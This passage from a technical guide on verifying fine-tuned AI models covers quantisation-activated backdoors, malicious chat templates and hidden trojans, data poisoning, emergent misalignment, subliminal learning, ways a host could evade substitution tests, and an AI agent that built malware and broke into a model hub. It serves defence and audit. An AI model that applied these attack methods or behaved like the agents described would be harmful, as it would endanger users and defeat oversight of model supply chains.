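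A verified training record gives some protection here. Li and colleagues had to train their adapter with special objectives that treated the full-precision and quantised bases differently. If the manifest fixes the loss function and a proof covers every step, a supplier can't add such objectives. A user who downloads a finished model without a record doesn't get this protection.

Li and colleagues propose that the customer run the adapter twice on the same inputs, once with the full-precision base and once with the quantised base in its intended settings. The customer then compares both sets of decisions with the correct ones and looks for groups of inputs where quantisation has added errors. The customer must repeat the test after changing the settings. The test can only find errors on subjects that the inputs cover, so if the attacker chose one restricted drug and the test has no questions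 about it, the adapter will pass.

Another option is to repair the converted model. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compares each layer's output on harmless text before and after quantisation, and adds a small correction that undoes the largest differences. In one test, a manipulated Llama model with 3 billion weights fulfilled 5.1% of harmful requests at full precision and 91.1% after quantisation. The full correction reduced this to 1.1%, and a smaller version, which needs about 3.2% more memory, reduced it to 3.3%.

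Some older defences did as well as ReQOR in that test but largely failed against the newer kind of attack in *Widening the Gap*, while ReQOR still worked. ReQOR uses the full-precision model as its reference, so it cannot remove a backdoor that is already active in that model. The repaired model also has a new hash and needs its own evaluation.

### Chat templates and hidden data

A released language model needs a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and usually a chat template. The template is a small program that runs before every answer and turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. It can add instructions that the user never sees. GGUF files contain the template as well as the weights.

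Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face, which the security project Malspark published in November 2026, found attackers using templates in this way. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the roughly 3.27 million repositories scanned held GGUF models. The five malicious models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and Faisal reports a count of 2,807 the next day. These counts may include repeat downloads by the same person, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

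In three of the models, the template was written to make AI agents fetch and run a script. The other two contained a Windows trojan after the last tensor, the final block of weights. The usual programs for running GGUF models never read that part of the file, so the trojan couldn't start by itself. The template made the model show users a command that would start it.

The account behind these two models uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. It added the harmful instructions on 26 November, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes. A marketplace that checked the templates only at upload would have approved both models, but a check for data after the last tensor would have found the trojan on the first day.

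The template is part of the file, so a user who had recorded the file's hash on 24 November would also have noticed the change two days later. Marketplaces therefore have to check every new version, and users should request a specific version by its hash instead of the latest one.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. KIberblick found that Ollama, another hub, was still offering a model file with the same hash as a file in one of them. Hubs could use hashes to find such copies automatically, but an attacker can change a file's hash by changing a single byte.

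The safetensors format stops anyone from hiding data after the last tensor, because its loader rejects a file with unexpected extra data. It does not solve the template problem, since models in that format keep the template in a separate file.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured what a template can do without any change to the weights. They tested 18 models in four programs for running them. When the backdoor's trigger appeared, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, while answers to questions without the trigger stayed as good as before. Hugging Face's automated scans flagged none of the altered files.

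Fogel and colleagues also counted 1.8 million GGUF files on the hub and found only 3,130 different templates in them. A marketplace could review those templates once, store their hashes, and hold back any upload with an unfamiliar one. That would take far less work than testing every model for hidden instructions.

### Loading code and wrappers

Some repositories contain code that runs when a user loads the model. Scanning the weights doesn't protect the user if this code is harmful, because it can run before the program reads any weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes two fake models that an AI agent uploaded in November to steal passwords and keys. The second contained no weights and drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and the researchers found no victims.

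Loading programs normally ask for permission before they run custom code from a model repository, but that safeguard can fail. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image models, checked a repository in one request and loaded it in another. Someone who changed the repository during the roughly 0.3 seconds between them could get unchecked code to run, according to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026). Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the loading step. A verifier can make the same mistake by checking a repository and then downloading it again for use, so it should hash the files it has checked and run only those.

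A wrapper is code around the model that prepares its inputs or edits its answers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack in which a wrapper and a settings file together change what the user sees, while the weights stay intact. The change takes effect only if the two files match, so a scanner that examines them separately may find nothing suspicious. In the five recent models for which Arif and colleagues give detailed results, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases without defences and in 68% to 82% with them.

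One of these defences signed only the weights, and the altered output still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases. Such a signature can't stop a wrapper from running, so even this modest drop probably comes from differences in how the outputs were displayed or read. A signature that covers the wrapper and settings blocks the attack, because changing either file makes the signature invalid.

These figures may overstate the danger to someone who only downloads the files. The wrapper also needs a secret key that isn't in the published files, and somebody has to place it on the machine that runs the model. Without the key, the output stays normal. The experiment is therefore closer to an attack by a dishonest company that installs or hosts the model than to one by an anonymous uploader. The changes it tested were also harmless, such as adding a banner.

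### When the tested model is not the released one

A supplier can also publish test results for one model and release another. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement mentioned that the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, but the version that users could download was different. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. When the site tested the public version, it ranked around 32nd, whereas the experimental version had ranked second.

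In that case the supplier chose which version to submit. An intruder can create the same mismatch after release, as happened with the DeepSeek model at Prime Intellect.

To prevent such mismatches, the evaluator can sign a record that ties the result to everything that affects the answers. For our order, it might contain:

```
model file:      SHA-256 hash of the merged and quantised file
other files:     hashes of the tokenizer, template and loading code
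precision:       4-bit, as stored; no conversion on loading
program:         name, release and hash of the program that ran it
sampling:        temperature 0, at most 500 tokens per answer
test set:        SHA-256 hash of 500 harmful requests
scoring:         SHA-256 hash of the scoring program
result:          refused 487 of 500
```

A user can then hash the downloaded files and compare them with the record. The experimental Llama 4 would have failed this comparison on the first line of the record. If the supplier later changes the template or the format, the old result no longer applies, and the marketplace should remove it from the listing until someone repeats the evaluation.

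The record still depends on the evaluator's honesty, and the supplier may not want to hand over the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment. The protected program loads the model and the test questions, computes the score, and produces an attestation quote that ties the score to hashes of the code, model and test set. This hides the questions from the supplier and the weights from the auditor. The paper tests a prototype on Llama 3.1 models. The method has the weaknesses of any trusted execution hardware, so the supplier should not own the machine.

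A zero-knowledge proof avoids the special hardware. In *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues have the supplier commit to secret weights and prove that those weights produce the stated score on a public dataset. The supplier has to prove the calculation behind every answer, so proving a long evaluation of a large language model takes a lot of computation. Unlike a proof of training, this proof does not have to cover backward passes or optimiser steps.

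Neither method shows how many versions the supplier tried. The supplier could evaluate 20 adapters that differ only by chance, release the one with the highest score, and give a valid proof for it. If the marketplace requires suppliers to register each evaluation before running it, users can at least see the number of attempts. The supplier might also have trained on the test questions, so the evaluator should keep them secret until it has the hash of the final file.

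### Silent updates and cheaper substitutes behind an API

Customers of a hosted model have no file to hash, and the provider can change the model without telling them. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers on one benchmark fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers had no public list of changes and no way to select the earlier version.

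A provider can also save money by answering some or all requests with a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. About 45.8% of the endpoints failed an identity test, and one advertised as GPT-5 gave answers characteristic of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to detect changes made to a model after the last proven step. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantised models scored almost the same as the originals. A provider can make detection even harder by replacing the model for only some requests.

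Zhang and colleagues ask the service for random numbers or strings instead. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased differently. Suppose the genuine model outputs 7 in 40% of cases and a substitute does so in 15%. If the provider always uses the substitute, about 20 answers give an 85% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the provider uses it for only 30% of requests, the overall share of sevens is 32.5%, and achieving the same detection and false alarm rates takes about 300 answers.

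The real test uses many more features of the answers and calculates in advance how many requests it needs. Among pairs of commercial models that the test can distinguish well enough, it detected substitution 85% of the time on average when 30% of the answers came from the substitute. Its false-alarm rate was 1.7%. When the auditor already had samples from the substitute, the test estimated the substitute's share to within four percentage points.

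A difference does not always mean fraud. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers offering the same model, the test found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantisation and other software differences. A dishonest provider could also evade the test by recognising requests for random numbers and sending them to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses everyday questions, which are harder for a provider to single out. The auditor needs the weights of the genuine model, so the test doesn't work for closed models unless their developer runs it. For each answer, the auditor's copy computes how surprising every token is. The score is

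z = Σ (s(t) − H(t)) / √(Σ σ²(t))

where s(t) is the surprise at token t, H(t) is the surprise the model would expect there, and σ²(t) is its variance. An answer from the genuine model should usually have a score near zero, and one from another model will often have a much higher one.

Honest providers use different settings, which can shift all the scores together. The auditor first adjusts the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, so that the scores centre on zero. The auditor then counts the answers that score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 200 genuine answers would include about 0.3 of these on average. The auditor sets the limit on this count higher than that, based on tests of the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

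The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a provider that claimed to offer Qwen3.8-27B but answered some requests with another model. The requests used the provider's default settings.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
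| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Across all models and settings, the test had at least a 69% probability of detecting a 10% share of substitutes in 13 of 16 cases. In a setting with short answers, two older tests detected none under the same calibration. The last row of the table shows a serious gap, though, because an older release of the same model is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money. Doubling the requests to 400 did not improve the result for a 10% share.

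The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 honest endpoints. At 6.9%, an honest provider tested every month has a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. After a positive result, the auditor should therefore repeat the test with new questions before accusing anyone. Each repeat costs less than $0.16 in API charges.

In our example, the customer could also ask the model the marked questions it planted in the training data. If the provider had replaced the fine-tuned model with the base model, the signature would disappear from the answers. A quantised copy would probably still produce the signature, so this check would not detect a change of format.

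Providers can offer stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment. The attestation quote would contain hashes of the loaded weights, template and program, along with the precision. The customer's connection also has to end inside the protected program and use an encryption key that the quote covers. Otherwise the provider could show a valid quote from one machine and answer requests on another.

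## Why a run that kept the policy can still produce a harmful model

Suppose the supplier in our example ran all 3,125 steps on the registered data, stayed within the quotas, carried out the safety training and delivered the weights that the proof covers. The customer would know how the supplier made the model but still wouldn't know how it would behave.

If T is the training procedure, W₀ the base model, D the dataset, P the settings in the policy and s the seed, a sound proof establishes that the delivered weights are

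θ = T(W₀, D, P, s)

The customer also wants to know whether a model with weights θ gives acceptable answers to every input it might receive. In principle, W₀, D, P and s determine those answers, because the same run in exact arithmetic always gives the same model. But nobody can yet work out the answers from them without running the model, and running it on every possible input is infeasible.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's internal activations on test questions, recorded before fine-tuning on a narrow task, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. These predictions are statistical and cover only the chosen questions, so they don't guarantee how the model will answer others.

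### A few hundred poisoned examples

An attacker can make a compliant run produce a harmful model by adding a few bad examples to the permitted data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many it takes. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

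Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and they made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. It taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B learned to fulfil harmful requests that contained the trigger while still refusing those without it.

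In our order, 250 examples would be 0.125% of the data and 2.5% of the medical quota. If they came from the public dataset named in the manifest, they would have the right licence code and valid Merkle paths, and every check in the proof would pass. A toxicity filter might catch harmful answers, but it would not flag an example with an ordinary question, three odd words and a correct answer in German.

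The 250 figure comes from training from scratch, so the fine-tuning results are a better guide to our order. They suggest fewer examples might be enough. The largest fine-tuning dataset was half the size of ours, but a formula fitted to the GPT-3.5 results implies that doubling the dataset raises the number of examples needed by only about one.

The training settings matter more. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. The GPT-3.5 runs also used batches of one, so each poisoned example had its own training step, while in our order the program would average its gradient with those of 63 others. In the Llama runs, which used batches of 32, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. That makes 250 plausible for our order, but the study did not test our settings.

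Shuffling the training examples fairly doesn't prevent the attack either. In the Llama tests, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the run. It mostly failed when they all came at the start, or when they came at the end of a run with a falling learning rate. A seed issued by the customer stops the supplier from choosing the order, but the shuffle also spreads the poisoned examples through the run, which helps the attacker.

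### Narrow training with broad effects

Training data can also cause harm that nobody planned. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws without any warning. The model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of test tasks, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it advised a user with marriage problems to hire a hitman.

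On a set of selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear in their tests when the users in the training data had asked for the same insecure code, for instance for teaching. A filter that examined only the answers therefore could not have distinguished the harmful dataset from the seemingly harmless one.

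Betley and colleagues report that other researchers produced misalignment rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. If the permitted medical examples in our order contained bad advice, the model might become harmful well beyond medicine.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models showed the effect with both random seeds used, and each had more than 200 billion weights. This evidence suggests that the 7-billion-weight model in our example would be fairly safe.

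Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link to size. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. For each kind they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the share of answers showing the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, scored 0.217, slightly more than a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights.

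These scores come from one training run per model and dataset, and some have other possible explanations. Ministral also became less capable, so part of its score may reflect plain mistakes. The LoRA adapters left parts of many Qwen3.8 layers untouched, which may explain why the model barely changed. Rao, Gong and colleagues also reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. A customer therefore can't rule out the effect based on the model's size or the data's subject.

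Researchers also disagree about early stopping, a remedy that affects training policies. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is reliable, because in their runs the model kept improving at the task after misalignment appeared.

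If Schreiber and Goldstein are right, a supplier that completes all 3,125 steps could deliver a worse model than one that breaks the policy by stopping sooner. To allow for this, the customer could specify in the manifest a test for the saved checkpoints and a score at which training must stop.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

In most real datasets, any bad examples are mixed with many good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the good examples can hide the resulting misalignment without removing it. In one test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

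The difference was larger for insecure code. When 20% of the data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the evaluators told the models to write their answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%. Some misalignment remained when insecure code made up only 5% of the data, the share our order allows for medical examples.

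Later training on good data reduced the effect but didn't remove it. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when given the coding instruction. The safety-training stage in our order might therefore produce a model that passes its evaluation but still misbehaves when a question resembles the bad part of the training data. Customers have a reason to insist that evaluators get access to that data, because evaluators can then write test questions that imitate it.

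Even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Our order puts safety training after fine-tuning, which should help, but a customer who fine-tunes the delivered model again may undo some of the safety training.

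### Traits passed on through generated data

Suppliers often use one language model to write training examples for another. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that the second model can pick up traits of the first from text unrelated to those traits. They call this subliminal learning.

In one experiment, researchers told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

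Misalignment spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues made a teacher misaligned by training it on insecure code, then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number sequences it wrote. After training on these sequences, the student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a filter removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment, the student's answers were misaligned about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

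The effect depends on the two models starting from the same weights, or from weights that behave very similarly. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem about a single small training step, and a simple case shows the idea. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student learns to copy them by reducing the squared error, its first step is a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ, and

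Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Whatever the prompts are about, the student therefore moves either partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait or at a right angle to it. The theorem doesn't show how strong the trait will become over a whole run.

Later experiments found the effect in more realistic text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on accurate paraphrases written by a teacher model that had a preference for a particular animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new tasks, but its strength varied. In a summarising task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

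Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) claims in its title that it does. A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites, says instead that the effect occurs at every rank with the right learning rate and enough data. Our order uses LoRA, so neither view gives the customer a reason to rule out the effect.

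The customer can reduce the risk by requiring the supplier to record which model wrote each example, and by forbidding examples from models that share the base model's starting weights. A program can check the recorded names against a list, but the customer has to trust that the names are right, because reading the examples wouldn't reveal a false name.

Other kinds of inspection look more promising. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gave a teacher its trait by adding a fixed steering vector to its internal activations. The gradients of the data the teacher then produced were correlated with that vector, which might help auditors find hidden signals. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified nearly every student's trait from its weights alone.

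### What the base model already contains

A proof of fine-tuning starts from the hash of the base model and takes those weights as given. If somebody planted a backdoor in them, the proof will still be valid. LoRA leaves those weights unchanged, so the adapter could counteract the backdoor but not remove it from them.

Some backdoors fade with further training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples when all the poisoned ones had come first. The team also retrained a GPT-3.5 Turbo model whose backdoor made it switch to German. About 100 examples of answering German questions in English reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But these examples targeted the unwanted behaviour directly, and a customer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't write them.

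Backdoors may be harder to remove from larger models. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors they had planted in Anthropic's Claude models survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and models that wrote out hidden reasoning before answering. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024, using models with at most 7 billion weights, that backdoors producing gibberish survived later training but most of those disabling refusals did not. There is no general rule yet for how much clean training is enough to remove a backdoor.

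Training on clean text can make a backdoor harder to find. In one experiment, a poisoned Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights sometimes reacted to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text quickly stopped these false reactions, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly. With fewer phrases setting off the backdoor, a tester is less likely to find it by chance.

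### How far testing can close the gap

A test set of 500 harmful requests can show how a model usually responds to such requests, but it is very unlikely to contain a secret trigger. Even a three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible values. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take more than 30,000 years.

Some backdoors are practically impossible to find by testing a model's responses. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir described how to use digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any classifier. The altered classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid signature and gives the attacker's chosen answer if it is. As long as nobody can forge the signatures, a tester who can only send inputs and doesn't have the secret key has no practical way to find an input on which the altered and original models differ.

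A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check, so the same paper gives a second construction that hides the backdoor in the random numbers used to create the model. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with the full weights and training data, assuming that a problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers a simple type of model built on random features, and a similar one covers small networks with a single hidden layer. Neither proof covers language models or implies that the backdoors people plant by poisoning data are undetectable.

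Scanners look for traces that those backdoors leave. One 2025 scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. It relies on a backdoored model's tendency to complete that output when given the first few words. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published by Microsoft researchers in February 2026, describes another scanner, which relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. This scanner gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then tests phrases from them for the unusual attention patterns and outputs that a trigger causes.

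The Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that made a model write vulnerable code, it found working triggers in five of six. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The scanner also needs the model's weights, and an attacker who knows how it works could design a backdoor that leaves fewer traces.

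Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning pose a different problem for these scanners, because there may be no fixed trigger or output to find. To detect them, the evaluator needs broad behavioural tests and questions modelled on the training data.

### What a training proof still contributes

The best defense of training proofs is that they leave a cheater far fewer options. The table covers the case where every training step has a sound proof and the customer supplies a seed that also fixes the adapter's random starting values.

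| How harmful behaviour could get in | What happens |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps the adapter after training | Its hash does not match the proof |
| The supplier trains on undeclared examples | They have no path to the registered root |
| The supplier adds a hidden goal to the loss function | The steps do not follow from the registered one |
| The supplier picks random starting values that contain a backdoor | They do not match the customer's seed |
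| Someone poisons the data before registration | The proof passes, but the examples stay on record |
| The base model already has a backdoor | The proof passes |

The fourth row addresses part of the 2022 result. In the construction based on random features, the attacker follows the training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Using a seed the attacker didn't choose prevents this, so the record of the training process protects against tampering that no efficient inspection of the finished model can reveal.

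Shang and Chen make a similar case for proofs that limit how much the weights may change. They write that such a proof serves "to narrow the space of possible modifications", not to replace tests of behaviour. They also argue that planting a backdoor usually takes larger or more complex changes than honest fine-tuning. But limiting weight changes is weak protection against misalignment. Studies cited by Domingues and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, and our order allows rank 8.

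The fifth row shows how a proof can help after a failure. Suppose users discover that three odd words make the model answer in German. The customer can search the 200,000 registered examples for those words, and the source note in each leaf shows where any poisoned examples came from. If they came from the customer's own support logs, the supplier did what the customer asked. If the search finds nothing, the base model is the most likely source. Without the commitment, the supplier could remove the poisoned examples before handing over the data and blame someone else.

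A word search of the training data would not detect subliminal learning, but auditors could apply better methods to the same data as researchers develop them. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data come from as well as how the models behave. A registered dataset makes this possible only if someone keeps the data, because a hash can't restore deleted examples. The manifest should therefore require the supplier, or an independent custodian if the data are secret, to keep the dataset for as long as the model is in use.

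## Accepting, holding or rejecting an update

A marketplace or customer will usually have to decide on an update with some of the evidence missing. It should therefore write down beforehand which evidence is essential and what it will do if that evidence is missing. Otherwise, a marketplace under pressure to publish will probably accept a well-known supplier's update without it.

### An admission gate for models

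Tan and colleagues describe a "promotion gate", a program that checks every model file before it enters an environment the organisation trusts. With each file, the supplier sends training claims, which describe how it made the file, and release claims, which describe what the file contains and how to run it safely.

| Type | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data and sampling rules | Names, versions and hashes of the datasets |
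| Training | Code and settings | Version of the scripts, hash of the settings and seeds |
| Training | Software and hardware | Hash of the software environment, processor and driver versions |
| Training | The run itself | Start and end times, hashes of the log and the resulting file |
| Release | Identity of the file | Name, version, hash and, if available, the signer |
| Release | Safe format, no undeclared code | Scan results and the scanner's version |
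| Release | Results of basic tests | Hash of the results |
| Release | Permissions the model needs | A list of network, file and GPU access |

The gate checks the file's format against the organisation's rules, verifies any signatures and scans for harmful code. It can also use reports from security tools that monitor a trial run for problems such as unexpected network connections. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the file and records the reasons.

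Quarantine is for files that lack evidence. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no known signer and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate holds the file and lists what is missing. The supplier can then sign the file or repackage it in a safer format. If a trial run shows suspicious behaviour, the organisation can block the file instead.

The paper presents a design and a test plan but no results. Tan and colleagues intend to try the gate on a compromised software package, malicious models collected from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. They will measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. They also plan to count false alarms on clean models, which is just as important because a gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on the first measure.

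The gate receives some training claims only as hashes. A hash of the settings is of little use by itself, but the gate can compare it with the hash of the settings in a registered manifest. A marketplace can also add checks that Tan and colleagues leave out, such as rerunning training steps.

### The example order at the gate

In our example, the marketplace has to make its most important demands before training, because some evidence can't be created later. The supplier must register the manifest, the Merkle root of the dataset and the hash of the base model, then wait for the customer's seed. It must also agree to save a checkpoint every five steps, use repeatable settings on a stated type of GPU, and keep the data. The contract should state who may see the data, how quickly the supplier must answer questions, and how much of the payment the marketplace will withhold until it decides.

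When the update arrives, the gate runs the cheapest checks first. It hashes every file, verifies the signatures, and looks for custom code, unfamiliar chat templates and data after the last tensor. If the update passes, the marketplace compares the weights with the base model, reruns a random sample of steps, repeats the conversion and evaluates the exact file that users will download. The record might look like this:

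```
manifest:         registered before training            pass
base model:       hash matches the published weights    pass
stage records:    all five present, signatures valid    pass
fine-tuning:      313 of 3,125 steps rerun, all match   pass
safety training:  no examples supplied for steps
                  101 to 200                            missing
weight change:    rank 8, attention layers only         pass
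conversion:       repeated, same hash                   pass
evaluation:       refused 487 of 500, minimum 480       pass
decision:         quarantine
```

The gate blocks an update if any check fails, quarantines it if any evidence is missing, and otherwise allows it.

Suppose the supplier explains that the missing safety examples came from another company, whose licence forbids sharing them. The marketplace could send an auditor whom both companies accept, or ask the supplier to repeat the stage with examples it may share. Repeating the stage is probably easier, because 200 steps take little time. The good evaluation score can't replace the missing evidence, because 100 steps on unknown examples could be enough to plant a backdoor.

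The marketplace also needs a deadline, after which missing evidence counts as a failed check. Without one, a supplier could avoid a rerun that would expose a violation by claiming to have lost the checkpoints. Even an honest supplier that forgot to register the dataset before training can't produce that evidence later, but it can either train again or offer the model without a claim about its training data.

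An approval applies to one set of files. If someone changes the template, the marketplace must review the new template and repeat the evaluation, but the training evidence still applies if the adapter has the same hash. For a new quantised version, the marketplace must repeat the conversion and the evaluation. If someone merges the update with another model, the merged model needs its own decision, and the marketplace needs evidence for both parents.

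The system that checks updates can itself be attacked, because it has to open files from untrusted sources. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent broke into the hub in July through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses to run code on a machine that processed uploads. The agent then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it replaced the affected credentials. Users who had recorded hashes of their models before July could check that their own files had not changed.

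A marketplace should scan uploads on isolated machines that hold no passwords or signing keys. An intruder who obtained the key used to sign approvals could approve any file.

### What each check offers

The costs below are for the example order and use the speeds from earlier sections.

| Check | Faults it can catch | What the supplier must reveal | Cost | Whom the customer still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
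| File hashes and signatures | A file changed after signing | Nothing beyond the files | Seconds to minutes | The signer |
| Signed stage records | A missing stage, a swap between stages | File hashes and settings | Seconds per stage, plus setting up the rules | Whoever signs for each stage |
| Trusted execution environment | Skipped steps, altered settings, undeclared data | The training program | Special hardware, a small slowdown on one GPU | The chip maker and the machine's owner |
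| Rerun of 10% of steps | Widespread cheating, but a single bad step only one time in ten | Sampled batches, checkpoints, code | About 20 minutes, plus 13–50% longer training | The auditor |
| Rerun of every step | Any departure from the declared steps | All data, checkpoints, code | About 3 hours, plus 13–50% longer training | The auditor |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The same, if the tolerance is tight enough | Hashes and the manifest | 15 hours or more | The makers of the proof software |
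| Comparison with the base model | A different base model, changes in forbidden layers | The weights | Minutes | Nobody, if both models are public |
| Marked examples in the data | A supplier that ignored most of the data | The model's answers | About 1% more training | Nobody, but the supplier may find the marks |
| Repeated conversion | A doctored conversion | The adapter, build settings and calibration file | Minutes | Nobody |
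| Tests of the finished model | Bad behaviour on the tested subjects | Access to the model | Varies with the tests | The evaluator |

For an order of this size, rerunning every step is cheaper than proving every step, and an auditor can require the rerun results to match the originals exactly. A proof makes sense mainly when no auditor is allowed to see the data.

None of the checks in the table shows that the permitted data are harmless, so somebody also has to inspect the data.

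### Choosing checks by what is at stake

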